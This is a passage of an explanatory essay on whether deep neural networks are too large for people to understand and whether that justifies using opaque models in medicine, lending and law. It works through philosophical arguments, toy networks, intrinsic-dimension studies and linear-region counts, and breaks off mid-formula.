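# Are deep neural networks too large for people to understand, and does that justify opaque models in high-stakes decisions?

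## The claim that deep networks are too large to understand, and the argument built on it

A neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers, such as the pixel values of an X-ray, into another, such as the probability that the patient has pneumonia. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple operation (commonly, replacing a negative total with zero) and passes the result to the next layer of units. A deep network has many layers. A training procedure, not a programmer, chooses the parameters by adjusting them over a large set of examples until the outputs come close to the right answers.

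The image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in deep learning in 2012 had 60 million parameters and 650,000 units, according to *Deep Learning*, a critical survey of the field by the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018). Language models now have billions of parameters, and some have trillions. Many researchers and vendors conclude that a deep network has too many parameters for any person to process (the size claim).

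Some people also argue that if nobody can process a model's parameters, demanding an explanation of the model is pointless, and regulators, doctors and judges should accept or reject it on its measured results. This is the argument from size. It matters most in high-stakes settings, where an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty or livelihood. Researchers call a model opaque, or a black box, when people cannot account for its outputs by inspecting it. They call a model interpretable when its builders designed it so that a person can follow its calculation, as with a short list of rules.

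### A network with nine parameters

A very small network shows what the parameters do. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and has two hidden units, h1 and h2, between its input and output. Each unit has one multiplier, or weight, for each number it receives, and one constant that it adds at the end.

| Unit | First weight | Second weight | Constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | 1 (on x1) | −1 (on x2) | 0 |
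| h2 | −1 (on x1) | 1 (on x2) | 0 |
| output | 1 (on h1) | 1 (on h2) | 0 |

Those nine numbers are all the parameters there are. The hidden units replace negative totals with zero, which mathematicians write as max(0, …), so the whole network is:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
output = h1 + h2

If x1 = 7 and x2 = 3, the total for h1 is 7 − 3 = 4, which stays 4, and the total for h2 is 3 − 7 = −4, which becomes 0. The output is 4 + 0 = 4. If x1 = 2 and x2 = 5, h1 becomes 0, h2 is 3, and the output is 3. If the two inputs are equal, the output is 0.

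The network computes the absolute difference between its two inputs. The totals x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 are the same number with opposite signs, so at most one is positive. The network turns any negative total into zero and adds the two results, which gives the distance between the inputs. Someone who knows this can predict the output for any pair of numbers without remembering the nine parameters. A person who had memorised the parameters but not noticed the pattern could work out any single output, with some effort, but still couldn't say what the network is for.

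A language model with 70 billion parameters also does arithmetic on stored numbers, though it uses some operations besides these. At one parameter a second, without sleep, a reader would need about 2,200 years to get through them. A thousand readers could divide the work and finish in a little over two years, and a computer can read the same file in minutes. The harder problem is that after reading every number, the readers would still have no short description of what the model computes, like "absolute difference".

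*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that researchers can define an image-recognising network in under 100 lines of code and inspect any quantity inside it after training. In one sense they have a complete description, yet the paper's authors know nobody who feels that they grasp how the trained network works. The paper compares tic-tac-toe, where three rules applied in order of importance are enough for unbeatable play, with Go, where unbeatable play needs so many rules that nobody can know the number. If a large network is like tic-tac-toe, a short description exists and somebody may find it, but if it is like Go, the search may never end. The paper allows that researchers may one day find an intermediate language that describes trained networks compactly.

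### Three things called "high-dimensional"

Writers on this subject often say that deep networks are "high-dimensional", and they mean at least three different quantities.

One measure of a network's size is its number of parameters. Another is its number of input variables, the items of data it receives. A colour image 200 pixels wide and 200 high supplies 120,000 of them, since each pixel has three colour values. A third measure is the number of activations, the values that the units take for a particular input. The nine-parameter network has two input variables and three activations, which are 4, 0 and 4 for the inputs 7 and 3. The activations change with the inputs, but the parameters stay the same.

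These counts can vary independently. A network with the same two inputs and a million hidden units would have 4,000,001 parameters, but with suitable values it would compute only the absolute difference. Many image networks slide one small filter across the whole picture. A filter with nine weights and one constant has only ten parameters, but it produces 39,204 activations on a single-colour image of 200 by 200 pixels.

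The literature mixes counts of parameters, input variables and activations. Wang, Kaushal and Khullar (2020) counted parameters, in the millions, when they set out the black-box problem for doctors in *Should health care demand interpretable artificial intelligence or accept "black box" medicine?* *AI in Cardiac Imaging* says it may be computationally intractable to work out how each of millions of input variables contributes to an output. *12 Plagues of AI in Healthcare* refers to hundreds of representations stacked across hundreds of layers, which is closer to a count of activations. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe large models as "trained on datasets involving trillions of parameters", which attributes the parameters to the data rather than the model.

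The loose wording matters because evidence about one quantity does not carry over to another. For example, *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) presents a theorem under which the complexity of an accurate explanation grows exponentially with dimension, and applies it to high-dimensional financial data. The dimension here is a property of the data. A lender could reduce it greatly by cutting the number of input variables from 500 to 10, but halving the number of model parameters while keeping all 500 variables would not change it.

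### The argument, step by step

Few people state the argument from size in full. Laid out, it runs as follows.

1. No person can process as many parameters as a deep network has.
2. So no user can understand the model.
3. Opaque models perform better than understandable ones.
4. Better results matter more than understanding.
5. So opaque models are acceptable in high-stakes settings.

Researchers can test the first claim, about how much people can process, by giving people models of increasing size and asking them to work out the outputs. The test is unnecessary for a model with 70 billion parameters, but it is informative for much smaller ones. If people already fail with a few dozen parameters, then a model doesn't need billions to exceed human capacity, and many supposedly simple models exceed it too.

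The step from there to "no user can understand the model" assumes that understanding a model means processing its parameters, an assumption its proponents rarely state. The nine-parameter network is a small counterexample. *12 Plagues of AI in Healthcare* says only that no human can comprehend the network "in full detail". A radiologist who wants to know whether a network responded to the tumour or to a label at the edge of the scan needs much less than that. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) relies on the same distinction when it argues that AI systems are not indecipherable under the notions of explanation that the law uses.

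Philosophers disagree about whether a network's size makes it unintelligible. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) uses an imaginary credit-scoring system to describe three reactions to the array of connection strengths inside a network. Some people doubt that anyone can say what the system represents. Others suppose that it represents things so alien that humans could not express them. A third group thinks that the content is humanly comprehensible but that researchers need sophisticated tools to extract it. On the third view, size does not establish that a network is unintelligible, or at least we cannot draw that conclusion until the tools are available. Research relevant to this question includes conceptual and mathematical work on what size rules out, laboratory studies of network internals, and tests of whether explanations of single decisions match what the model computed.

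Step 3, that opaque models perform better, is an empirical generalisation that people often assert as common knowledge. "The more accurate the algorithm, the harder it is to interpret", the computer scientist Sameer Singh told Forbes, as quoted in UC Irvine's *Don't Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2018). *Beware explanations from AI in health care* says that many of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration use black-box models, perhaps because people believe such models perform better on images and genetic data. That remains a belief until someone compares both kinds of model on the same data. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who opposes opaque models in high-stakes decisions, disputes the generalisation. Sokol and Flach say in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) that engineers who regard predictive performance and explainability as inherently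 incompatible are mistaken. Babic and colleagues think the answer varies from case to case. A simple model that performs equally well may be hard to find, and sometimes may not exist. One clue to whether it exists is whether the data have a simpler underlying structure that a small model could use.

Step 4 contains an ethical judgement, and the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm has defended black boxes on that question. Step 4 also assumes that test results will hold up in use, and the record of hospitals and courts provides evidence about whether they do. Whether opaque models are acceptable depends on all of this and on the law.

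If nobody can explain a model, that is a good reason not to order its owner to explain it, but an equally good reason to use a different model. The claim about size, even if true, does not settle which response is right, so the argument depends on its claims about performance and about what matters more.

### One premise, two conclusions

The best-known advocate of judging networks by their results is Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found deep learning. In December 2018 he told the magazine Wired that a trained network holds about a billion learned numbers, and that it would be disastrous if regulators insisted on explanations. He wanted them to regulate based on performance instead. Data Science Central's *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton*, an undated blog post, reports that a range of experts objected. Its author sided with Hinton, arguing in part that most western countries already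 have laws against discrimination and that these apply to AI too. The author also suggested running a second, simpler algorithm to explain the first when someone needs an explanation. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are too large to understand, because it assumes that a readable explanation is possible.

Wang and colleagues, writing for physicians in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, state only the premise. They say that deep learning models are difficult to understand because they rely on vast amounts of data and have millions of parameters. They ask whether doctors should therefore demand more insight.

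Babic and colleagues come closest to defending the whole argument today. They write that models are often black boxes because their architecture or number of dimensions makes predictions hard for human users to understand. They dismiss the usual remedy, the post hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the output afterwards; Babic and Cohen had earlier called it "fool's gold". They consider interpretable models laudable but hard to build for text and images. They conclude that people can trust a reliable model without understanding it, provided that it is also justifiable, meaning that someone can give acceptable ethical reasons for how its use distributes benefits and harms. One of their examples is a model that ranks patients for scarce donor organs, where explaining how the model computes the ranking would not show that the ranking is fair.

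With that proviso, their position differs somewhat from the argument numbered above. A model with excellent measured results but an indefensible pattern of winners and losers would satisfy steps 3 and 4 and still fail their test. Outcome testing, which judges a model by its measured results without examining how it reaches them, would also have to consider whether the outcomes are morally defensible.

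Marcus starts from the same fact as Hinton but draws the opposite conclusion. Deep learning systems have "millions or even billions of parameters", he wrote, and their developers can identify these only by position in the network, such as the value of a certain node in a certain layer. An ordinary programmer gives a stored quantity a readable name, such as "last character typed". Marcus called the lack of transparency a potential liability in medical diagnosis and financial trading, where users might like to know how a system reached a decision. He did not claim to know how much it would matter in the long run. He thought it might not matter at all in a robust, self-contained system, but that engineers who build a network into a larger system need to be able to find its faults.

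He differs from Hinton largely in his view of the measured results. He cited a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on sixteen systems that answered questions about a paragraph of text. When Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to the paragraph, such as a made-up one about a different football final, average accuracy fell from 75% on the standard test to 36%. Those systems are long obsolete, and their failure rate is no guide to current ones, but a standard test can still fail to reveal this kind of weakness. People who rely on outcome testing have to think of the right tests, and knowing how a model works can help them do so.

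Other researchers have drawn a similar lesson from not understanding these networks. The computer scientist Jeff Clune said in an article published by Scientific American that the people who make the networks understand them no better than they understand a human brain. In the same article, Andrea Vedaldi of Oxford imagined a network trained on old mammograms that flags healthy-looking tissue as suspicious, perhaps because it has detected real markers of cancer that no doctor knows. For this reason, the article presents deep learning as a tool to use with caution.

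### Opacity that has other causes

If deep networks are too large to understand, their size is one of several sources of opacity. Jenna Burrell distinguished three in 2016, and much of the later literature has adopted her division, including *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018).

Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity. In the first, a company or a state keeps the system secret. In the second, which she called technical illiteracy, the person concerned cannot read code, which is a specialist skill. The third arises from machine learning itself. In a passage quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), she attributed it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". Training settles on whatever combination of numbers lowers the error, and that combination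 need not correspond to the categories in which people reason, such as "smoker" or "late payer". This mismatch defines the third form of opacity, and size makes it worse.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which adapts this division, stresses that each form of opacity calls for its own remedy. A court or legislature can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, and training or expert help deals with illiteracy. Only the mismatch calls for new science or a different kind of model. So the argument from size, even if sound, does not justify a vendor in withholding a scoring formula with a dozen coefficients. Defendants and loan applicants cannot examine such a formula because the vendor keeps it secret.

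These forms of opacity can also combine, sometimes to the advantage of decision-makers. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats decision-makers as agents whose interests differ from those of the public they serve. It argues that they can use technical opacity as cover for withholding information that anyone could understand, such as the objective developers set, the input variables they chose and the data they used. It adds that designers may strategically choose an opaque system when a transparent one could do the job nearly as well. The paper argues from incentives and doesn't measure how often this happens. Still, it gives a reason to scrutinize the claim that opaque models perform better when it comes from people who would have to make the disclosures.

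*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* narrows the size claim further with a distinction from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Experts face training opacity when they cannot say how the training data led to the parameters, and inference opacity when they cannot say why the model gives a certain output for a certain input. The paper ties inference opacity to the number of parameters, and training opacity to how sensitive the learning procedure is to small changes in the data, even in the order of the examples. A tiny network can therefore have training opacity without inference opacity. Nobody could tell from the parameters of the nine-parameter network what examples had produced them, even though anyone can follow it from input to output.

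### Users and auditors

Whether deep networks are too large for people to understand may depend on which people are meant. A user is someone who acts on a model's output or is subject to it, such as a doctor with patients waiting, a judge or a rejected loan applicant. An auditor is a specialist who examines the model on behalf of others and has months to do it, with software and access to the parameters. *Justifiability and AI* refers to "human users", and it is easy to extend this to "any human" without noticing.

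Rudin described one kind of black box as too complicated for any human to comprehend. Sokol and Flach instead propose a continuous spectrum of understanding that depends on who is looking and what that person already knows. They borrow a distinction between functional and structural understanding from research on mental models. Someone with a functional understanding of a light switch knows that pressing it turns on the lamp. Someone with a structural understanding also knows about the circuit, the current and the hot filament, and can apply that knowledge to other circuits. Most users have a functional understanding of most technology, but an auditor who has to say whether a model will fail in a new hospital needs something closer to a structural one.

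The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* observes that it is not clear that everyone needs or can benefit from understanding a model's mathematical parameters, though its developers might. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* raises the worry that explanations of AI may be too technical for lay people, politicians and even scientists in other fields.

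The size claim is close to a truism for users, but it is an open question for auditors. An auditor can use a computer to read the parameters instead of reading them one by one, run the network on chosen inputs, record the activations, and alter some of them to see how the output changes. Whether these methods yield understanding of a large network is an empirical question. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) allows for either answer. It says that the sheer number of nodes, weights and connections makes a system opaque in practice to a very high and "potentially insurmountable" degree. It attributes opacity in principle, where no user or developer may be in a position to understand the system, to training rather than size, because the system sets part of its own program during training without a human necessarily overseeing the process.

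If auditors can understand what users cannot, the argument from size fails at step 2 for regulators, who could require an audit without needing patients or borrowers to understand the model. An audit would not serve every purpose, though. US fair credit laws, for example, require some disclosure to applicants about why a lender rejected them, and a clean audit of the whole model does not explain an individual rejection. Auditors also need access to the model. If the vendor withholds the parameters, a specialist can do little more than a user can, which is to try inputs and look at the outputs, and the obstacle is then secrecy, whatever the model's size.

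## Does size by itself make a model unintelligible? Conceptual and mathematical arguments

The philosopher Anders Søgaard argued in 2024 that the number of parameters alone stops an auditor from explaining a network's outputs, even if the vendor gives the auditor full access to the network. His analysis is useful because he separates size from other proposed causes of opacity in deep networks and checks them one at a time.

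He starts from the distinction between inference opacity, which concerns a model's outputs, and training opacity, which concerns the origin of its parameters. In both cases the test is whether experts can give the explanation "upon inspection". He then lists five properties that nearly all deep networks share, and reaches these verdicts:

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference opacity? | Enough for training opacity? |
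| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | The model has very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It computes with values on a continuous scale, not with symbols | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its output is not a simple weighted sum of its inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | The values inside it have no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | It learns from small batches of examples, in a particular order | No | Yes |

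Some researchers try to make networks readable by rounding their internal values to a few levels or by replacing curves with straight lines. If Søgaard is right, neither method will make a network transparent while it keeps its millions of parameters.

### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard takes a model that people regard as transparent, adds one property, and asks whether the model has become opaque. If it has, he counts the property as sufficient for opacity. He adds properties rather than removing them because removing one cause may not remove the effect when there are several. His example is a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences. Shortening the sentences won't make it easy.

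He starts with a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions, and a small Naive Bayes classifier. Naive Bayes uses the training data to estimate how common each class is and how often each input value occurs within it, then multiplies these proportions to find the class that best fits a new case. One of his trees assigns 1 to red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 to red boxes and blue cylinders. It is easy to follow, yet it is nonlinear, since no weighted sum of colour and shape separates the two groups. A small Naive Bayes classifier is also easy to follow, although it computes with probabilities, which are continuous. So neither nonlinearity nor continuity is enough to make a model opaque.

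Søgaard also chains two threshold operations of the kind networks use. The first returns 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise returns x. The second takes that result, f, and returns 4f + 3 if f is above 15 and otherwise returns x. With a little work, a reader can see that the chain returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. A longer chain would be harder to understand, but Søgaard attributes that to its length, which is a form of size.

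Søgaard argues that hidden units resemble the compound quantities scientists use all the time, against philosophers who complain that the units stand for nothing in the world. Mass, for example, is volume times density, and a decision tree that splits on mass is no harder to read than one that splits on volume and density. The meaning of a compound is lost only when it combines very many input variables, which is again a matter of size.

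Incrementality does cause training opacity, even in a tiny network, because the final parameters may depend on the order of the examples. By contrast, anyone can recompute a single entry in a Naive Bayes classifier by counting cases, even if the classifier has a million entries. But the order of training does not affect inference opacity. An untrained network's random starting values could in principle match a trained network's parameters, and the two networks would then be equally easy or hard to follow.

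The remaining possible source of opacity is size. Most readers could not follow a decision tree with millions of nested questions. Naive Bayes is a less obvious case, because a reader can consider each input variable separately. Many specialists would say that it stays transparent at any size, since a reader could pick out the variables that matter. Søgaard replies that there may not be a short list of important variables. He imagines a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. For a 50-word review, one might explain the result by saying that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, and for a 100-word review, that eight outweighed four. As the reviews get longer, the list of important words becomes too long to hold in short-term memory. Large trees and large Naive Bayes classifiers are therefore opaque too, and deep networks have no special kind of opacity.

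From this he draws his "bold hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque. He admits he cannot prove that size is the only sufficient cause, since a proof would have to cover every possible cause. He also considers the objection that the five properties might make a model opaque together, even though four of them cannot do so alone. He replies in part that some other models, such as random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) trained on a stream of data, are large, instrumental and incremental, yet often count as transparent. This reply creates a problem for him, because his own argument implies that a large forest should be opaque.

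### Do large linear models belong with large networks?

In 2022 the philosopher John Zerilli distinguished fathomable models, which a person can contemplate as a whole, from intelligible ones, which a person can at least inspect piece by piece. On his account, a linear model with few input variables is both, a linear model with thousands is only intelligible, and a deep network is neither.

Søgaard's counterexample is a small classifier that outputs a probability, with an added rule that reports "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The rule is nonlinear, so Zerilli would have to call it unintelligible, though a child could apply it. Søgaard adds that programmers can generally translate deep networks into decision trees, so anyone who finds all networks unintelligible should find all decision trees unintelligible too.

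The counterexample shows that a model need not be linear to be intelligible, but Zerilli is right that linearity helps. In a linear credit model with 10,000 input variables, one more late payment changes every applicant's score by the same amount, which anyone can look up. In a deep network, the effect may depend on the applicant's other 9,999 values. Søgaard accepts that such interdependence makes networks more complex. So two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how many questions about them have short answers.

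### A network with 8,001 parameters and one idea

We can test Søgaard's result on the nine-parameter network described earlier, which computes the absolute difference between two numbers. Suppose we replace each of its two hidden units with 1,000 copies and divide the output unit's weights by 1,000. The 2,000 hidden units have two weights and a constant each, and the output unit has 2,000 weights and a constant, for a total of 8,001 parameters.

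For the inputs 7 and 3, the thousand copies of h1 each produce 4 and the copies of h2 produce 0. The output unit multiplies each 4 by 0.001 and adds the results, which gives 4, as before. The output is also unchanged for every other pair of inputs.

The added size does not make the network opaque to someone who knows how it was built, since they can predict every output. A person given only the list of 8,001 numbers would probably notice that they repeat, but the repetition is easy to hide. Multiplying one copy's incoming weights by 2.5 and dividing its outgoing weight by 2.5 leaves the output unchanged. If each copy is rescaled by a different factor and the units are put in random order, the list looks much more like noise. A short program could still find the copies almost at once by rescaling each unit so that its first weight is 1 or −1, and then grouping the units that match.

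Calling size "sufficient" for opacity usually means that every large model is opaque, and this network is a counterexample to that claim. Søgaard's examples show only that some large models are opaque, namely those without a short list of factors that matter. A tree with a million branches is opaque in this way only if its branches do roughly a million different things.

Søgaard could defend the stronger claim by appealing to the words "upon inspection". If inspection means reading the numbers without help, the disguised network is opaque to everybody, and so is any long enough list. Size is then sufficient for opacity, but hardly anyone would dispute that result, and it has little bearing on what an auditor can find out. If inspection includes what auditors do, such as sorting the units, running the network and altering it, the network is transparent and size is not sufficient. Søgaard notes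 that reordering ten items in a layer gives more than 3.5 million equivalent arrangements, so even deciding whether two networks compute the same function can be hard. Reordering alone is a much bigger problem for a reader than for a program, which can sort the units first.

This network is redundant by design. Networks produced by ordinary training may be quite different, and we would have to measure them to find out.

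### Which facts about a model does a person need?

Much of this debate goes back to a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009 when discussing computer simulations in physics and biology. A system is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that matter for explaining what it does. It is essentially opaque to that person if they cannot come to know all of these elements, given practical limits of time, money and computing power.

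Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies the definition to machine learning and argues that the parameters may be the wrong elements to look for. Developers typically have all the parameter values, yet they are often the first to ask for explanations. In a system that scores loan applicants, the bank clerk who operates it needs to know what to enter under "income" and "address", and which output is the risk score. The engineer who maintains it needs to know what happens between input and output, which may involve learned features that don't correspond neatly to single parameters. Several learned features can share the same units, which researchers call superposition. Zednik adds that better analytic tools reduce what is impossible to know. On this reading, a huge number of parameters makes a network essentially opaque only if a person needs to know the parameters, which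 is not the case for the network with 8,001 of them.

In 2016, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton stated the size claim more exactly, using the idea of simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every step of the calculation to the output in reasonable time. Like Søgaard after him, Lipton applied the test to every kind of model. A linear model with enough input variables, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

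Lipton also distinguished a model's total size from the work needed to produce one output. A balanced decision tree with about a million endings needs only 20 questions for each case. A patient could check her own result in a few minutes, though nobody could survey the whole tree. An ordinary deep network has no such shortcut, because it uses nearly all its parameters for every output.

Simulatability is a demanding test, but it is not the same as understanding. In *Digging deeper with deep learning*, Beisbart combines several philosophical accounts of understanding why something is so. A person needs an explanation that is correct in its central respects and leaves out irrelevant information, and must accept it with some justification and be able to draw inferences from it. Beisbart cites Henk de Regt's view that a theory is intelligible to people who can draw such inferences without exact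 calculation.

Beisbart writes about understanding things like the weather, but the conditions also apply to networks. Someone who knows that a network computes an absolute difference can see that swapping the inputs, or adding 10 to both, doesn't change the output. A complete list of the 8,001 parameters would fail as an explanation because most of it is irrelevant. The demand for justification is harder to meet. An auditor who guesses "absolute difference" after trying a few inputs is right but can't yet rely on the guess. She can prove it for this network, but for a large trained network she often can't prove that her explanation is right.

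### Explanations that are partly false

Fleisher (2022) argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that an explanation may even contain deliberate falsehoods. His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law falsely treats the molecules as if they never interacted, and a more accurate equation exists. Still, students who learn the simple law gain some real understanding of how gases behave.

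Fleisher's other example is a model of vampire bats, which share blood with bats that have failed to feed. The model treats the sharing as a repeated game between two players, in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. None of this is true of bats, but these false assumptions remove other influences and make it easier to see how sharing benefits bats in the long run. Philosophers call such deliberate misdescriptions idealisations.

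He then applies the idea to LIME, a method for explaining a single decision of an opaque model. LIME alters the input slightly many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum to them. The weighted sum works quite differently from a deep network and sometimes gives a different output. Babic and colleagues dismissed post hoc explanations for these two reasons, but Fleisher answers that the gas law has the same faults. Like the gas law, LIME's weighted sum is simple enough for people to grasp, and it marks factors that make no important difference by setting them to zero. It also focuses on the pattern people care about, such as how a small rise in income would affect a loan decision.

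If Fleisher is right, there is no particular size at which a model becomes impossible to understand. Economies and nervous systems also have far too many parts for anyone to follow, yet scientists understand something about them. This argument works well against the claim that nobody can understand a large network at all, but less well against the doubt that anybody can understand one well enough for a high-stakes decision.

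The comparison with physics also overstates LIME's merits. Physicists know when the gas law breaks down, but a rejected applicant who receives a LIME explanation usually doesn't know its limits. Fleisher concedes that current methods often disagree about which input variables mattered, and that adversarial attacks can defeat some of them. He claims only that nothing in principle prevents such methods from giving understanding. He also reports that Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter noticed the same similarity to scientific models and took it as a reason for doubt.

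### A short summary or a faithful one

Søgaard, too, thinks that summaries can reduce inference opacity, at a price. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* leaves out a great deal, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. Researchers who study automatic summarising have found that the more freely a summary abstracts from a text, the more sentences it contains that the text does not support. Søgaard sees the same trade-off between brevity and faithfulness in explanations of networks. If f is the network and g the simpler substitute, the task is to find the g that minimises

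discrepancy between f and g + λ × size of g

where λ sets how much we value brevity. Removing parameters from the network itself doesn't go nearly far enough. Søgaard notes that researchers have deleted 19 out of every 20 parameters with only a small drop in performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000.

The network with 8,001 parameters involves no trade-off, since "absolute difference" is both short and exact. If we add one more hidden unit, h3 = max(0, x1 − 100), with an output weight of 5, that summary is still exact whenever x1 is 100 or less. But for the inputs 110 and 100, the difference is 10 and the output is 10 + 5 × 10 = 60. If x1 is a patient's age, the summary is right for nearly every patient and badly wrong for a few. The average discrepancy would be small, but a doctor treating a 110-year-old needs to know about the error.

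Søgaard's formula doesn't specify which cases the discrepancy should cover, and in high-stakes settings this choice may matter as much as the value of λ. In this example, one extra clause makes the summary exact again. How many such clauses an exact summary of a trained network needs depends on how much the network has learned, and the number of parameters may greatly overstate that.

### How many numbers does training need?

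Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, devised a way to estimate the overstatement. They begin with a toy problem in which the task is to choose 1,000 numbers so that the first hundred add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on, until the last hundred add up to 10. The problem has 1,000 parameters but only ten conditions, so any solution can be changed in 990 independent directions and still meet all ten. They call the remaining ten dimensions the problem's intrinsic dimension.

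Nobody can simply count the conditions for a real network, so Li and colleagues restricted its training instead. Training normally adjusts all D parameters of a network. They generated the parameters from a much shorter list:

θ = θ0 + Pz

Here θ is the list of D parameters and θ0 is a list of their random starting values. P is a table of random numbers with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that all start at zero. Training changes only z. Changing one number in z moves all the parameters in a fixed random direction, so with a small d the network can reach very few of the possible combinations of parameter values. The researchers raised d until the restricted network achieved 90% of the baseline performance, generally that of the best normally trained network, and took that value of d as their estimate of the intrinsic dimension.

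| Task and type of network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole, fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), fully connected | 199,210 | about 750 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Atari Pong from the screen image, convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
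| Handwritten digits with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Large photograph collection (ImageNet), convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

For ordinary handwritten digits, the fully connected network needed only 0.4% as many adjustable numbers as it had parameters. Li and colleagues also tried 20 fully connected networks of different depths and widths on the digits. The largest had about 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, and much of that variation may have been noise. In these ordinary networks, too, the extra parameters mostly added redundancy, as the copied units do in the widened network.

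The random-label result shows that the measure reflects how much a network has to learn. When the labels follow no rule, the network has to memorise 50,000 arbitrary answers, and it needs 3.8 numbers for each. The ImageNet result shows that redundancy is not guaranteed. Li and colleagues ran short of time and memory before they could get a reliable estimate, and could say only that the network needed more than 500,000 numbers.

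This hardly makes the digit network easier to understand. The table P has about 149 million entries, which a computer regenerates from a single starting number, and each of the 750 trained numbers shifts weights throughout the network. Someone who memorised all 750 would learn nothing about how the network recognises a 7. The compressed file takes up only 3.2 kilobytes, about as much as a page or two of text, but the computer still has to do the full calculation for every image. A description can therefore be short without being readable. The result shows that a network with 199,210 parameters need not have learned something that takes 199,210 numbers to describe, but it doesn't show what the network has learned.

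The 90% threshold is also lenient. If normal training gives 85% accuracy, 76.5% counts as success. Li and colleagues found that matching the full accuracy of a finely tuned network can take nearly as many numbers as the network has parameters. In a medical test, the missing accuracy could be the reason for using a network.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) measured how many numbers had to be adjusted to adapt language models, already trained on large amounts of text, to specific tasks. To reach 90% of full performance at judging whether one sentence paraphrases another, RoBERTa-Large needed 207. For judging whether two questions mean the same, it needed 774. BERT-Base, an earlier and smaller model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same two tasks. In general, larger models needed fewer.

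The 207 numbers describe only the adjustment to θ0, which in this experiment is the whole pretrained model. A larger pretrained model needs a shorter adjustment because more of the knowledge is already in its original parameters, just as an experienced clerk may need only a one-line instruction for a new task. The shorter adjustment therefore doesn't show that larger models are simpler.

Research from 2026 supports the finding but also gives reasons for caution. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that, in one example, two methods of training a network to solve a physics problem needed only ten adjustable numbers to match the full network's error, though training took longer. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) reports that the measured value depends on the tolerance allowed and on the training procedure. In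 its experiments, networks that kept only their largest parameters and then trained further often reached a low error with fewer parameters than the random method required. Random directions are therefore a crude way to find a short description, and better methods may find shorter ones. A network with most of its connections deleted may also be easier to read than one in which every number affects everything.

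### How many pieces does the function have?

We can also ignore the parameters and measure the complexity of the function the network computes. A network whose units replace negative totals with zero divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a single linear formula within each. The nine-parameter network has two regions. Its output is x1 − x2 where x1 is larger and x2 − x1 where x2 is larger. The version with 8,001 parameters has the same two regions.

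A network of any size has only one region if all its parameters are zero. At the other extreme, researchers have constructed networks with 3n + 4 units that produce a zigzag with 2ⁿ teeth, so 64 units are enough for over a million teeth. Describing ordinary networks piece by piece would be hopeless if they were like that.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that with random starting parameters, the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows in proportion to the number of units, not exponentially. A unit creates a boundary where its total crosses zero, and with ordinary parameters the total doesn't go up and down enough to cross zero many times. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the number of regions along a line started close to the number of units, fell a little early in training, then recovered,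 and stayed near it throughout. They also found that adding a little random noise to the zigzag's parameters removed most of its teeth.

A two-dimensional slice through the inputs contains more regions, about half the square of the number of units, or 1,800 for a network with 60. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, found that the count stayed near this level even when they trained networks to memorise random data. They also proved a general upper bound on the average number of regions per unit of volume:

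(T × number of units)ⁿ / n!

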